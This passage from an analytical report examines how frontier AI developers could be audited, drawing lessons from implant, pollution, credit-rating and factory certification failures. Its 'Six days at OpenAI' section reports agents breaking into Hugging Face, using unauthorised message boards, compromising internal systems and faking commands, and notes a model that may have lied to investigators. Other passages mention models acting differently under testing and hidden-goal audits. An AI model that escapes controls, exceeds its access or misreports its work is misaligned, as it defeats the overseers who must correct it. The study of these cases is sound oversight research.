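Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that auditors of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply, which is little help when a manufacturer hides the evidence.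 Schmitt lost in the German courts, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by other women. European rules now require at least one unannounced visit to a medical device manufacturer every five years.

An unannounced visit would reveal less at an AI laboratory, where an auditor would see people at computers, than at PIP, where one might have noticed drums of the wrong silicone. The nearest equivalent of PIP's invoices is a record of computing power. An auditor who knows how much computing power a developer has, and what each part of it was doing, can look for an undeclared training run, much as TÜV could have compared PIP's gel purchases with the implants it made.

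The accounts would have to be very accurate. Suppose a developer's computers can perform 10²⁷ operations a month and it can explain 95% of their use. The unexplained 5% would come to 10²⁶ operations in two months, enough to train a model that would bring a company under Thomas's proposed industry body. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels of scrutiny to take the company's figures on trust.

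### Compliance, adequacy and levels of assurance

Many certificates would be accurate but would cover less than readers assume. A compliance review checks whether a frontier developer does what its framework promises, and Homewood and colleagues show how much such reviews could vary. In their "minimalist" version, an accounting firm reads published policies and organisation charts, the company announces only that a review took place, and it doesn't delay any plans, whatever the result. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and technical experts visit once a year, interview staff, examine the company's systems, and turn each promise in the framework into specific controls to check. The company publishes a summary and postpones some of its work until it complies in the most important areas.

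A company could describe either kind of review in a press release as an independent compliance review. A thorough review is valuable partly because of how people respond to it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and they note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But staff may censor themselves if they fear their answers will get back to those managers.

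An adequacy review examines whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptable. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) attempted part of this by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. The percentages depend on how the criteria are chosen and weighted, and they measure the documents rather than safety itself. But they illustrate why compliance is not enough, since a company could fully comply with a framework that scored 8%.

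Brundage and colleagues propose labelling audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long auditors stay, what they may see and whether they must trust the company. Their estimates date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already possible; $300,000–$600,000 |
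| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, logs, safety documents and staff | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, decisions and relevant messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Very difficult; several million dollars a year |
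| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Infeasible; several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In their view, one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if substantial investment began soon. Frontier developers could easily afford several million dollars a year, so the main obstacle to the highest levels is that the tools and methods don't exist.

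PIP, which hid drums of silicone, would probably have passed an AAL-2 audit, because auditors at that level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AI developers are more likely to cut corners through carelessness than to deceive auditors, and AAL-2 should catch much of that carelessness. But rivals in a race, or two governments that distrust each other, want to rule out cheating. Brundage and colleagues think that agreements between the United States and China might need AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide.

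### Scores from public evidence

Outsiders without access can still grade developers on what they publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned eight promises that companies had made to the White House into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to sixteen companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

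A zero could mean that a company protected its weights badly, or that it protected them well but published nothing about how. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, and a company could raise its score by publishing more. They are useful for finding promises that outsiders can't check, but they don't show which promises companies have broken.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what happens after an outsider finds a problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and independent evaluators from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a safety hazard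 under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. A new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access would have counted. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

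The 86% is the share of warnings that got no documented response, which may include faults that developers fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Developers have reasons to keep quiet about a fix, such as not wanting to advertise a weakness that older versions still have. The figure does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a problem they found still exists. A forest auditor who reports a major failure comes back to check that the owner has fixed it, and can suspend the certificate if not. The Belfer researchers recommend similar formal arrangements for AI, which would require developers to respond and to let somebody verify the repair.

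### Six days at OpenAI

Researchers got unusually deep access to OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at its offices for a total of six days in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added by OpenAI, about what the agents had done and why. The investigators were not to assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

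OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Within those limits, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their unedited reasoning. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either, which may well have been prudent.

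On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as writing that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" as a result. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that had sent them. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the main message board during the attack. This technique is useful for testing whether a company has handed over everything relevant.

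The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Unlike the trees in a forest audit, the agents could also make the records themselves unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run, though the fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

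OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR was free to describe the terms of its work and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that its investigators knew a developer might not invite outsiders back after a bad experience. This pressure, which a contract cannot remove, affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but METR stands by its findings.

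Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for bringing in respected researchers but object that it "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The investigation supports both points. It produced a detailed and often unflattering account of what the agents did, which the public would not otherwise have had from an independent source. But it could not be the basis for a certificate, because the agreement excluded most of what one would have to cover. The Decoder reports that, for a thorough investigation, METR wants to run the models itself, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases, all of which a company could allow.

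Developers have since offered more access. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Those at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that in practice redactions would be "a political and commercial question". The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. It also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

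OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with four organisations that began in November. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' training and controls. They will look at training, testing and internal use, so the pilot covers the period that a check before release would miss. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce, another participant, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot gives assessors much more access than a customer's account would, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;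 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised.

### Findings that expire

A forest certificate can last five years because a forest changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues expect parts of an AI audit to become misleading within days or weeks. The developer may retrain the model, connect it to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Even a change that looks minor can alter what the system will help people do. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good test results are weaker evidence for a model than for a product that cannot detect testing.

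Brundage and colleagues would check fast-changing things more often than slow-changing ones. Auditors would review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine new models and serious incidents as they arose, and use software to monitor live systems continuously. Each certificate would specify the model version and safeguards it covered, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changed. There is no consensus yet on which changes are important enough to count. Auditors could not keep up if every adjustment triggered a new audit, but a developer that decided which adjustments mattered would control when its own certificate expired.

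### Disclosure with government checks

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and does not depend on certificates. When they release a new model, they must report on their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the logic of such laws. Companies hold much of the expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and give public bodies ways to check.

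The approach suits a field where nobody can write a good detailed standard yet. It commits developers to claims in writing, makes false claims risky and gives the government evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the approach currently relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. SB 53 gives no official a routine right to test a model or enter a laboratory, and it does not require an independent audit. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also point to unsettled questions, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, which matters because a vague framework is easy to comply with no matter who enforces it.

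SB 53 adds two sources of information that an auditor on a scheduled visit lacks. The first is whistleblowers. People inside PIP knew about the silicone for years while TÜV was inspecting the company, and a single employee could have told the inspectors which invoices to ask for. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who noticed something alarming might not be protected. Whistleblowers also can't report a danger that nobody at the company has recognised.

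The other source is incident reports. Reports of ruptured implants led the French inspectors to PIP after eight audits had failed to. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of critical safety incident involve actual injury or death. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualified, since OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking, not deception.

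The fifteen days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI discovered it weeks after its staff saw the first signs. A developer with weaker monitoring might have taken even longer and would have had less to report.

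## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to report problems. This lesson from product certification carries over to frontier AI more directly than any other, because it depends on the auditor's incentives and not on the product. Economists have tested a remedy in a randomised experiment on polluting factories.

### How lenient auditors win business

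Suppose two auditors offer to inspect a factory. One fails a third of the plants it visits, and the other fails one in twenty. A manager who only needs a pass will hire the second, so the strict auditor must relax its standards or lose clients. The lenient auditor may also charge less, since taking measurements costs money and an auditor who has already decided the result can skip them.

An auditor who hopes to be rehired can give the client the benefit of every doubt without being bribed, and perhaps without noticing. A reputation for strictness has some commercial value, because a pass from a tough auditor is more convincing. But it wins business only if the people reading the certificate can tell tough auditors from easy ones and care about the difference. A bank lending to a company has reason to look closely because its own money is at stake, but most customers of a frontier developer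 have less reason to, since they would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe.

FSC relies on rotation, separate reviewers and accreditation to keep forest auditors honest. Comparable safeguards failed for pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

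*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored the results.

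The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
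- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For comparison, the colleges also re-measured some plants still under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and a suspicious number were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a reduction of 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

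Average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit.

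The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And if the fee didn't cover the work, nobody would do it. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is unusually easy to audit, because two people with the same equipment should get similar readings.

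### What a dozen developers could copy

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, so auditing a dozen developers once a year would cost something like $12 million in total, a small sum for this industry. Someone independent would have to hold the money and set the fees.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where the experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. Very few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and some of those specialise, so a lottery might send experts on AI deception to judge safeguards against biological weapons. An outside body could instead appoint auditors for their expertise and let a developer object for a stated reason, such as the auditor's ties to a rival. The developer would still be unable to shop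 for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. But a body with only three candidates would have too few left if it struck one off, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want rapid growth in the number of qualified auditors.

With only twelve audits a year, a second team could repeat part of every one. That team should not compete with the auditors for work, so government testing institutes are the natural choice for the role that engineering colleges played in Gujarat. They could rerun a test if the developer kept the same version of the model available. But they could not settle whether the developer's overall argument for safety was good enough, because two honest teams might disagree and no instrument could show which was right.

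For the same reason, auditors' pay could depend on accuracy only where somebody knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention one way round this from economic theory, in which the employer changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in 2025, though not to set anyone's pay. They trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but not see its weights or training data, failed. An overseer could plant such faults in copies of a model under audit and pay auditors partly by how many they caught. As long as the auditors couldn't tell planted faults from real ones, they would have to report both. But the developer would have to let the overseer alter its model without knowing what the fault was, because otherwise it could warn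 the auditor.

Gujarat also had a regulator with the power to act on a truthful report. Without one, an honest auditor of a frontier developer could expect most serious findings to draw no documented response, as happened to the evaluators in the Belfer Center's study.

### Credit ratings before 2008

The engineering colleges could expose a false pollution reading within days. But when an auditor judges that a disaster is unlikely, many years may pass before anyone learns whether the judgement was sound. Credit rating agencies faced the same delay before the 2008 financial crisis.

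Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely they are to be repaid. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but from around 1970 the big agencies began charging the issuers instead. In the 2000s, banks packaged thousands of mortgages into securities, which many investors would buy only with a top rating. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, compare their preliminary views and hire the one that suited it.

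The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that Standard & Poor's estimated a 0.12% chance that one type of top-rated security would fail within five years, but about 28% of them failed.

Leniency was only one cause. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell across the country, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But Duflo and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that financial interests affected ratings. Inside one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.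 Another study found that an issuer-paid agency's ratings differed more from an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Suppose that a crash severe enough to expose bad ratings has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that a lenient agency gets through ten years undetected is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

Over that decade, it would win business from stricter rivals and could point to an excellent record. An AI auditor that passed every developer would look just as good until the first catastrophe, and it would lack a long record of failures like the history of defaults that rating agencies had for ordinary bonds.

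### When one client is a large part of the income

Rating agencies got much of their mortgage business from a few banks. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined the agencies in 2008, it found that twelve banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals in its sample of subprime mortgage securities. An agency that annoyed one of them could lose dozens of future deals.

Frontier AI has a similar number of clients in the whole market. Suppose that a damning report makes a client 30 percentage points more likely to leave. A forest auditor with 500 clients of equal size then risks

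0.3 × 1/500 = 0.06%

of its income by writing one. An AI auditor with five clients risks 6%, a hundred times as much.

Even public officials can feel this pressure. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US federal agency, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised. According to a Senate investigation, Washington Mutual alone provided 12–15% of the agency's revenue. Examiners recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank over about five years, but the agency was slow to force the bank to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

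An AI evaluator that loses a client can no longer study that developer's newest models before release, and it relies on that access to keep its skills current and attract good staff. METR felt this pressure when working with OpenAI even though it took no fee, so paying auditors from a pooled fund would not be enough to remove it. Developers would also have to admit whichever auditor the fund sent.

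The prospect of ruin did not keep Arthur Andersen honest, which weakens the opposite argument that an auditor with a few famous clients will be more careful because it has more to lose from a scandal. Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after approving the accounts of Enron, a fraudulent energy company. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but that income mattered far more to the partners who handled the audit and judged whether to approve Enron's accounts.

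### The White House accord and its deadlines

The six companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 have agreed to use outside auditors, on terms they will largely set themselves. The accord, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", calls for the companies to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, after the companies had met the administration's AI task force, the White House published the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

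| Layer | What the accord asks for | Deadlines announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
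| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of these and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

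These are real improvements on what most of the companies had promised before. The controls cover training as well as release, and the auditor's findings go to directors, who may be more willing to hear bad news than the executives whose work the auditor is criticising. But the commitments are still voluntary and, as Stan points out, they don't set a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on the 31st.

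The accord also leaves out most of what Gujarat's reform supplied. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its biggest risks outside the audit's scope. Desai's own firm sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but the accord has these gaps regardless. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before work begins, published methods and independent reviews of assessors' work.

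Even that would leave the developer choosing and paying the auditor. The board committee could reduce the problem by appointing the auditor itself, as American law has required listed companies' audit committees to do since 2002. But directors are less independent when one person can replace them, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta, where he holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

The accord would be easy to improve. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He previously ran the SEC, so he has experience supervising the body that inspects America's accountants.

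### Licences, overseers and public money

A bill in Congress would make outside audits compulsory. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI law that included audits by independent verification organisations (IVOs) (Mintz, *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition*, 2026). Under its successor, the FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs would audit how the largest developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. An IVO could then lose its licence, and a developer could not keep an unfavourable report from the overseers.

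But developers would typically still select and pay their IVOs, which is why AI Frontiers opposes such schemes. The threat of revoking a licence is also weaker when few firms hold one. In 2005, US prosecutors let the accounting firm KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three big accounting firms. With two or three IVOs, the government would face the same difficulty from the start. The bill must also get past President Trump, who still opposed new federal AI legislation when the companies signed the accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

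The FRONTIER Act draws on "regulatory markets", an older idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In her scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for its business. Supporters argue that private regulators understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition will push them to find better, cheaper rules and keep them up to date.

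Licensing competing regulators could work well for driverless cars. The government could set a maximum accident rate and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded it. Regulators would then have to compete on cost and ingenuity, because leniency would raise their clients' accident rates. For catastrophic AI risk, the government has no such rate to measure. It would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Ball compares a similar plan of his to bank supervision, but the history of bank supervision includes Washington Mutual, whose supervising agency depended on its fees.

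Companies could also keep paying their auditors, but with a strong public overseer above them. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work, investigates failures and imposes fines. The law that created it also limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues consider credible oversight of auditors one of frontier AI's greatest needs. A dozen developers would need few enough audits that an overseer could inspect them all.

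Oversight of this kind finds bad work. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors judged that in 39% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure for all audits is probably lower, since inspectors tend to pick difficult ones. The 39% may mean that the overseer is doing its job, or that companies still get weak audits from the firms they pay after two decades of oversight. Either way, an AI overseer would be at a disadvantage, because the PCAOB can compare an audit with detailed accounting rules and no equivalent rules exist for AI. It would also recruit from the same small pool as the auditors. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of which of its audits would be inspected, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty over this and other misconduct.

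Governments could instead do the audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, having governments assess them could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from scratch. Officials would not depend on the developers for business, and they can handle classified information about weapons. The institute also describes weaknesses in a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would do little more than delay releases. Officials also answer to politicians, who may want a national champion's model approved or a critic's model held back.

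A levy on developers could combine public control with private expertise. An independent body would collect the money, appoint private auditors for fixed terms and pay them, while government testers repeated some of the work. This is the closest match to the Gujarat system. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar arrangement, an amendment under which a board would have assigned rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products. Opponents argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an officially assigned rating for a government endorsement. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put it into practice.

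The first of those objections has some force in AI, where testing methods need to improve quickly. The appointing body could address it by giving more work to auditors who found planted faults or whose results held up when others repeated their tests. Companies that prefer to choose their own auditors would be harder to win over. But the accord's signatories do not have to wait for a law. Before 31 December, any of them could ask an outside body to choose its auditor, sign a three-year contract that it cannot cancel because of an unfavourable finding, and place the whole fee with a third party in advance.

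## Learning and deterrence when the harm is rare and catastrophic

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient has to know which safeguards work. Certifiers usually learn this by counting failures, and they rely on firms having something to lose when their products fail. Learning and deterrence are both much harder when the failure that matters is a catastrophe that has never happened.

### How schemes learn from ordinary violations

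Certification suits chronic harm, which recurs often enough to count, such as pollution or underpayment. If one factory in five underpays its workers, an auditor who visits 15 factories at random will find at least one violation with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

Fifteen visits are enough to show that there is a problem, and a few hundred can measure it. If a scheme tightens its rules on pay records and the share of underpaying factories in a yearly random sample of 400 falls from 20% to 10% the next year, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the share stays at 20%, the scheme can try a different rule. It can also compare its auditors, and question one that finds violations at 2% of factories when the others find them at 20%.

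Nobody has to know in advance which rule will work, because the people running the scheme can find out later. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators have a similar advantage.

### Thirty thousand clean years

Catastrophe from frontier AI is a tail risk, a small chance of very large harm that is too rare to measure from past events. A standard that required each developer to keep its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 would not be especially strict, since ten developers at that limit would together have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a century.

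How long would a clean record have to be to show that developers met the standard? The formula for testers who repeatedly fail to get past a model's safeguards, p ≈ 3/n at 95% confidence, also works for *n* developer-years without a catastrophe and a yearly chance *p*. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Setting *p* to 1 in 10,000 gives

n ≈ 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 developer-years,

or 3,000 years with ten developers. Ten clean years at ten developers would rule out only a yearly chance above about 3% each. For the industry as a whole, a perfect decade would be consistent with a 26% chance of catastrophe every year.

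Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the developers' risks are independent and that the yearly chance is constant. Developers use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so they may share a flaw that nobody has noticed. If they shared every flaw, a safe year at ten developers would be no better evidence than a safe year at one, and the wait would be 30,000 years again. The yearly chance also changes as new models arrive every few months, and a safe year with a model that could not help design a pathogen is little evidence about the safety of one that can.

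Engineers met the same limit decades ago in aircraft software, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure. If the chance of failure changed over time, they would need even more testing.

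Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what somebody who starts with no opinion about a program should conclude after it has run for a time *t₀* without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has only an even chance of running as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, ten years without an AI catastrophe would justify no more than even odds that the next ten will pass without one. People also have other knowledge, which Littlewood and Strigini allow for. But in their example, an engineer who wants to be confident of a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand must essentially have believed the program would run that long before the test began.

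A development method's good record does not help much either. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. If a safety framework had worked for eight models, we could be 90% confident that it would work for the ninth. That figure assumes that all eight models met the standard, but we could observe only that none had caused a catastrophe.

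Aviation authorities certified such software anyway, by checking that its makers followed good practices, and airliners are very safe. But airliners have since flown hundreds of millions of hours, and after a crash the rest of the world can investigate and fix the fault. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back and noted that faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, which shifted the doubt to whether the simulations were realistic. They denied any fixed numerical limit to what engineers could show, but complained that the industry had collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices worked. They also warned against a retreat into "compliance-based schemes" that give people little reason to learn.

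### The factory fire in Karachi

SA8000 is a certification scheme for working conditions, created by Social Accountability International, a New York non-profit. RINA, the Italian auditor that later lost its forestry accreditation for six months, certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi to SA8000 on 20 August 2012. The factory burned down on 11 September, and more than 250 people died.

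RINA never visited the factory, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. It subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, a local firm with no accreditation of its own. A federal report on the fire found that the factory had no fire alarms and that both second-floor exits were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs, and grilles covered the windows. Survivors recalled that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about their working conditions.

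An attentive inspector could have seen much of this. Pakistan Today's *Safety Last*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that an inspector working for a European clothing company found a locked fire exit on each of his three visits, in 2010, 2011 and July 2012. RI&CA's inspection ended on 5 July 2012. Pakistan's government offered factories up to $4,100 towards the cost of an SA8000 inspection, but paid the full amount only if they passed. RI&CA's inspections led to 118 certificates between 2007 and 2012, while Bureau Veritas, a larger auditor, awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long.

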